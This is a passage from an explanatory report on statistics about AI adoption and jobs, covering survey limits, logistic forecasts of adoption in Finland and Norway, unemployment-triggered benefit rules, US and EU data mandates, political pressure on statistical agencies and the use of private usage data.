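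The question on AI layoffs would have the same problem of small numbers. If 2 percent of 7,500 businesses reported cutting jobs because of AI, the national figure would depend on about 150 businesses and their managers' opinions about the cause. A single yes-or-no question on AI use is easier to defend, but linking the larger business surveys to wage records would provide the same comparison without adding anything to this survey.

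### What linked data still cannot prove

Linked records might show that employment fell faster at firms that use AI, but they would not show that AI was the reason. A retailer that is losing customers may buy AI software to save money and lay off staff in the same year, but it might have laid them off even without the software. A growing firm may adopt AI while it is recruiting, which would make it look as if AI increased employment.

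Comparing trends before and after adoption helps only if the office knows when adoption happened. The Danish survey did not ask for the month of first use, which few people would remember accurately anyway, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to use ChatGPT's release as the dividing date for everyone. Interviewing the same workers or firms at regular intervals would date adoption much better, and labour force surveys already do this.

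The cleanest way to compare workers with and without AI is to assign access at random. Researchers have done this with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and any company with more staff than licences could hand out the licences by lottery. If the company gave the statistical office lists of the winners and losers, the office could follow both groups in its wage records for years, including those who moved to other employers. Such a study would measure how AI affects the people who get it, but not what happens to pay and hiring across an occupation once everyone has it. To estimate those wider effects, researchers still have to compare occupations by their exposure to AI and rule out other causes as best they can.

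## Using the figures for forecasts and policy

A ministry planning training courses for 2027 needs to estimate how many people will be using AI by then. In Finland's ICT survey, the share of people aged 16 to 89 who had used generative AI in the previous three months rose from 41 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026. Extending this rise in a straight line gives 75 percent in 2027 but an impossible 109 percent in 2029, so a forecaster needs a curve that levels off.

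### The S-shaped adoption curve

Use of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while few people have seen the technology, fastest when about half of its eventual users have it, and slowly again when only the reluctant are left. The standard formula is the logistic curve, *y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*a* − *bt*)), where *y* is the share of people using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that *y* approaches, *b* sets the speed of growth and *a* its timing.

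The calculation is easier with the ratio of current users to people who have not started yet but eventually will. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year.

| Finland | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in 2025 | 41/59 = 0.69 | 41/29 = 1.41 |
| Ratio in 2026 | 58/42 = 1.38 | 58/12 = 4.83 |
| Yearly factor | 1.99 | 3.42 |
| Ratio in 2027 | 2.74 | 16.5 |
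| Forecast for 2027 | 73% | 66% |
| Forecast for 2028 | 85% | 69% |

Both curves pass exactly through both Finnish figures, so the figures cannot show which is right. The formula has three unknowns, so with only two data points any ceiling above 58 percent fits. If sampling error could put each figure off by two percentage points, the forecast for 2027 ranges from 68 to 78 percent with the high ceiling and from 64 to 68 percent with the low one, so a result of 68 percent would fit either.

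Older data help almost as much as newer data in choosing between the two curves, which imply 26 and 20 percent for 2024. A ceiling can be calculated from three equally spaced rounds, and Norway's figures of 36, 54 and 69 percent give a ceiling of 88 percent. But the margin of error on the last figure is about two points, and changing 69 to 67 or 71 moves the ceiling to 79 or 100 percent. The estimate will become stable only once growth has clearly slowed, and the ministry will need it less by then.

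Breaking the figures down by group is more useful in the meantime. Tilastokeskus reports that generative AI use among Finns aged 16 to 24 rose from 67 to 85 percent in a year, and that 70 percent of people with higher education now use it. For the national rate to level off at 70 percent, use among everyone else would have to level off well below that. This is possible, since only a little over 10 percent of people aged 75 to 89 use it, but the group figures make a 70 percent ceiling look less likely.

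Statisticians can also ask non-users whether they expect to start within a year. They should then interview the same people again, because Latvia's figures show how quickly people who see no need for AI can change their minds. Suppose 12 of Finland's 42 percent say they will never start. Use could then reach at most 88 percent if none of them changed their minds, and 92 percent if a third did.

Surveys should include a separate question to identify people who tried AI and stopped, because a logistic curve can only rise, while measured adoption sometimes falls. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that a working paper from May 2026 put the share of US workers using generative AI at about 45 percent, while an August update to an adoption tracker put it at 40.5 percent. The lower figure may reflect workers who stopped using AI or a change in the sample, but a logistic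 curve would not have predicted it in either case.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Misjudged ceilings are an old problem. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to US Department of Agriculture figures on the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed. He set the ceilings largely by eye, and put them well below 100 percent for several southern states. The curves fitted closely, but when Robert Dixon revisited the data in 1980, he found that farmers had gone on to plant hybrid seed on nearly all the corn land in most states.

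The ceiling matters much less at the start of the curve. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of US firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2023 and 4.6 percent at the start of 2024. A logistic curve through these two figures gives 10 to 13 percent for September 2025, depending on whether the two dates are four or five months apart. The actual rate was 10 percent. Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 50 percent changes the forecast by less than one percentage point. A straight line would have given 8 or 9 percent, about as close to the actual rate.

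Firms' own forecasts also did well until November 2025, when the Census Bureau's new wording made them impossible to check. Because of that change, a sensible forecast of 11 percent for the end of the year would have looked badly wrong, even though AI use had changed roughly as predicted.

### Forecasting the effects on the economy

Forecasts of AI's economic effects often start from what the systems can do. Surveys show how far actual use lags behind those capabilities. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks.

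Survey figures can also help check a forecast's assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of their work hours and reported time savings equal to 2.2 percent of those hours, or about 0.35 hours saved per hour of use. Savings of 10 percent by 2028 would therefore require either that AI use reach about 29 percent of work hours or that each hour of use save much more time than it does now. Agents could increase the savings per hour of use because they keep working when nobody is at the keyboard.

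A series also gives forecasters a base rate, meaning how often something has happened so far. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023–24 what AI had done to their employment in the last six months, 2.6 percent reported a decrease and 2.8 percent an increase. Two years later the figures were 2.0 and 2.3 percent. The later round probably includes more light users, because of the new wording, and firms are poor judges of cause. Still, for 10 percent of firms to report AI job cuts next year, the share would have to rise fivefold, and it has not risen so far.

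Surveys of people also count AI use that involves no spending. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in May 2025, among an estimated 400 million weekly users. National accounts record transactions, so they largely miss the benefits to users who don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz compare the situation to the age of steam, when tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton but not the factory system that connected them.

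Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they can check whether they were right, and a published figure lets them do that. "Will Statistics Finland report in its 2027 survey that at least 70 percent of people aged 16 to 89 used generative AI in the last three months?" has a clear answer, unlike "Will AI be widespread in Finland by 2027?" The two curves above lead to different answers to the first question. The question should also specify what happens if the office changes the survey's wording or skips the round.

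Forecasters can then score their probabilities. In the common Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

### What decisions need

The closer a figure is to the point where a decision would change, the more precise it needs to be. The requirements below are rough judgements.

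| Decision | Figure | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to spend training money | Share of non-users who lack skills, by region | About 5 points | Yearly |
| When to extend unemployment support | Unemployment rate | 0.1 to 0.2 points | Monthly |
| School rules on AI | Pupils' use for schoolwork, by age | 5 to 10 points | Before each school year |
| Consumer protection | Share of adults harmed, by type of harm | A few tenths of a point | Yearly, with complaints in between |
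| Risk monitoring | Sudden rises in daily or personal use | Enough to see a jump of 5 points | Monthly or faster |

Allocating training money among regions requires a larger survey sample than one might expect. A survey that interviewed 1,000 people in each region would reach about 420 non-users per region at Finland's current rate. If 23 percent of them lacked skills, the margin of error on that figure would be four percentage points. It would grow to five points if the share of users rose to 73 percent, because the survey would reach fewer non-users.

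People setting school rules on AI don't need precise figures, but they do need data on younger pupils. In Finland, a little over half of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI in studies for a qualification in 2026, up from a little over a third the year before. No sensible rule depends on whether the figure is 50 or 55 percent. But most of the pupils the rules cover are under 16, and the EU survey does not require countries to interview them.

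### Laws that act on a statistic

Governments already tie some spending to unemployment figures. Under the US Extended Benefits program, states pay 13 more weeks of unemployment insurance when the share of insured workers claiming benefits over the last 13 weeks is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years, according to the Hawaii Department of Labor. New Jersey qualified in April 2020 with a rate of 5.55 percent, according to the US Department of Labor's *Notice of a Change in Status of the Extended Benefit (EB) Program* (2020).

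This rule suits a sudden recession but not lasting job losses. Suppose a state's rate has been 3 percent for years, doubles to 6 percent because of AI and stays there. In the first year at 6 percent, the bar is 120 percent of 3, or 3.6 percent, and the state qualifies. The bar rises to 5.4 percent in the second year and 7.2 percent in the third, so the extra benefits stop although unemployment has not fallen. The rate also covers only people who have a claim to benefits, so it misses graduates who never get a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

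Anthropic (2026) also criticises these triggers for starting late and unevenly across states. The company proposes tiers of policy for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and a still more severe disruption. It prefers the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. It would also have governments watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

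Members of Congress have made similar proposals. Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs. The tax would start at 2 percent of the value of the tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write) a company processes or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking site PRIA. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent on a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them.

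None of these proposals uses a figure on AI use. That is sensible for income support, since a family that has lost its wages needs help whatever the cause. It is less sensible for a tax on AI companies, because a recession unrelated to AI would raise their tax. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey bill that takes the opposite approach and would give 26 more weeks of benefits to workers displaced by AI. Somebody would have to decide the cause of each dismissal, which the worker seldom knows and the employer may have reason to hide.

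Policies with sharp thresholds also need precise statistics. A US law from 1992 cut the length of extra federal benefits if national unemployment averaged less than 7 percent over two months. The Los Angeles Times' *Dip in Jobless Rate Leads to Cuts in Extended Benefits* reports that this happened the next year, when the rate slipped to 6.9 percent in May and returned to 7 percent in June. Today a net change of fewer than 50 survey answers can move the rate by 0.1 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds that 20 years ago it could confirm a change of 0.18 points in one month, and now needs two months. A sliding scale is safer than a threshold, because a small error causes only a small change in what people receive or companies pay.

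### Mandates for better data

US lawmakers have asked for data on AI but have had more trouble agreeing on what to do with them. A directive that Congress attached to the 2026 federal budget encourages the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to evaluate AI's effects on work, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". The Foundation for American Innovation describes the letter from nine senators in spring 2026 as a follow-up to that directive. The Department of Labor is also building an AI workforce research hub to bring together government and private data. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer told FedScoop that the hub was almost finished.

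The pending bills take two routes, and the more promising one strengthens existing surveys. The AI DATA Act would require the Census Bureau to ask firms about AI every quarter for ten years, according to *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office. The act would also write the time-use survey, the job openings survey and the long-term youth studies into law. The ten-year requirement is the most valuable part, because the bureau could not quietly drop the questions when money ran short.

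The other route is to require employers to report what AI has done to jobs. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require them to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, and it would also give the research hub a legal basis. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require employers to report every year on how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in July, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

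Such reports depend on employers naming the right cause, and the old reports on jobs moved abroad suggest that employers would miss most of the effect. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills by a research centre on AI governance, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Employers' reports could still help identify firms to study.

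The EU sets numerical targets and uses its ICT surveys to track them. Its Digital Decade program, adopted in 2022, aims for 80 percent of people aged 16 to 74 to have at least basic digital skills by 2030, and for 75 percent of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI. Eurostat measures digital skills with its household survey and firms' use of these technologies with its business survey. In 2023, 56 percent of people in that age group had at least basic digital skills.

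Neither target measures the spread of AI well. A firm that uses cloud computing but no AI counts towards the 75 percent. The skills figure depends on which activities people carried out online or on a computer in the last three months, so it may fall if they hand those activities to AI, even if they get more done. The EU has no target for the share of people who use AI, and a reason not to add one is that targets affect measurement.

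### Late, distorted, unfunded or unwelcome figures

An annual survey can be out of date by the time a government acts on it. Finland published its 2026 results on 27 November, so a minister writing rules for the school year that began in August had only the 2025 figure of a little over a third of young people using AI in their studies, when the true share was already above half. Projecting the curve forward a year would have been better than quoting the old number, provided the minister labelled the result as a projection.

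Governments that set targets may be tempted to change the measurement. A ministry that had promised 75 percent AI use could raise the rate by asking about all AI instead of generative AI, naming more products, or counting only internet users in the denominator. In the earlier example of 100 invented adults, changing only the wording raised the rate from 31 to 76 percent. The Census Bureau had good reasons for broadening its question in 2025, but if the US had set a target of 15 percent of firms, it would have met the target as soon as the wording changed. The ministry should therefore set the target and leave the wording to the statistical office.

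Statistical agencies are short of money even in rich countries. BLS has not yet been able to run the large field test required by its $60-million-a-year plan to modernise the Current Population Survey. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for BLS to study AI's effects on work, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The survey itself should be funded first, because new AI questions would do little good if its sample were shrinking.

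Political pressure is harder to fix with money. On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers. Revisions are routine, because some employers respond late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. McEntarfer's four-year term did not protect her, because the law lets the president remove a commissioner early.

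An official who fears dismissal could spoil the data on AI without falsifying anything. Because the questions are new and optional, the office could leave out the one most likely to embarrass the government, and nobody would see the result. Laws that require particular questions and release dates fixed in advance both reduce this risk. This also matters to forecasters, because a published figure can settle a disagreement only if both sides trust its publisher.

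### Would private data do the job sooner?

Private data are available sooner than official statistics. AI companies know how many people used their products yesterday, so one might reasonably ask why governments should spend years on surveys. ADP's payroll records showed young workers falling behind in jobs exposed to AI months before researchers found the same pattern in government records. Coyle and Poquiz expect official statistics to show the changes AI brings only after long delays, since even the categories need updating first.

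Fast figures are not much use if nobody can tell what they cover. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that companies define their data inconsistently and often keep them from researchers. Anthropic, which publishes more than most about how people use its models, says that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story" and asks for more investment in statistical agencies. Companies would also have a conflict of interest if a tax or a duty depended on their own figures, because they would have some control over when it applied.

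The better plan is to use both. Goldschlag recommends standard definitions for the companies' usage data, as well as the matching of customer lists described earlier. According to EconoTimes, a task force set up by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, proposed in December 2026 that BLS run a partnership to combine government, state, business and education data. The proposal has no confirmed government funding.

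A statistical office could already use private data to fill the gaps between surveys. If a group of AI companies reported 8 percent more Finnish users in October 2026 than in the spring, the office could raise its 58 percent figure and publish a provisional estimate of about 63 percent. If the 2027 survey then showed that people's use had grown much more slowly than the companies' numbers, the office would know that the companies were counting something else, such as second accounts, and could correct the following year's provisional estimates.
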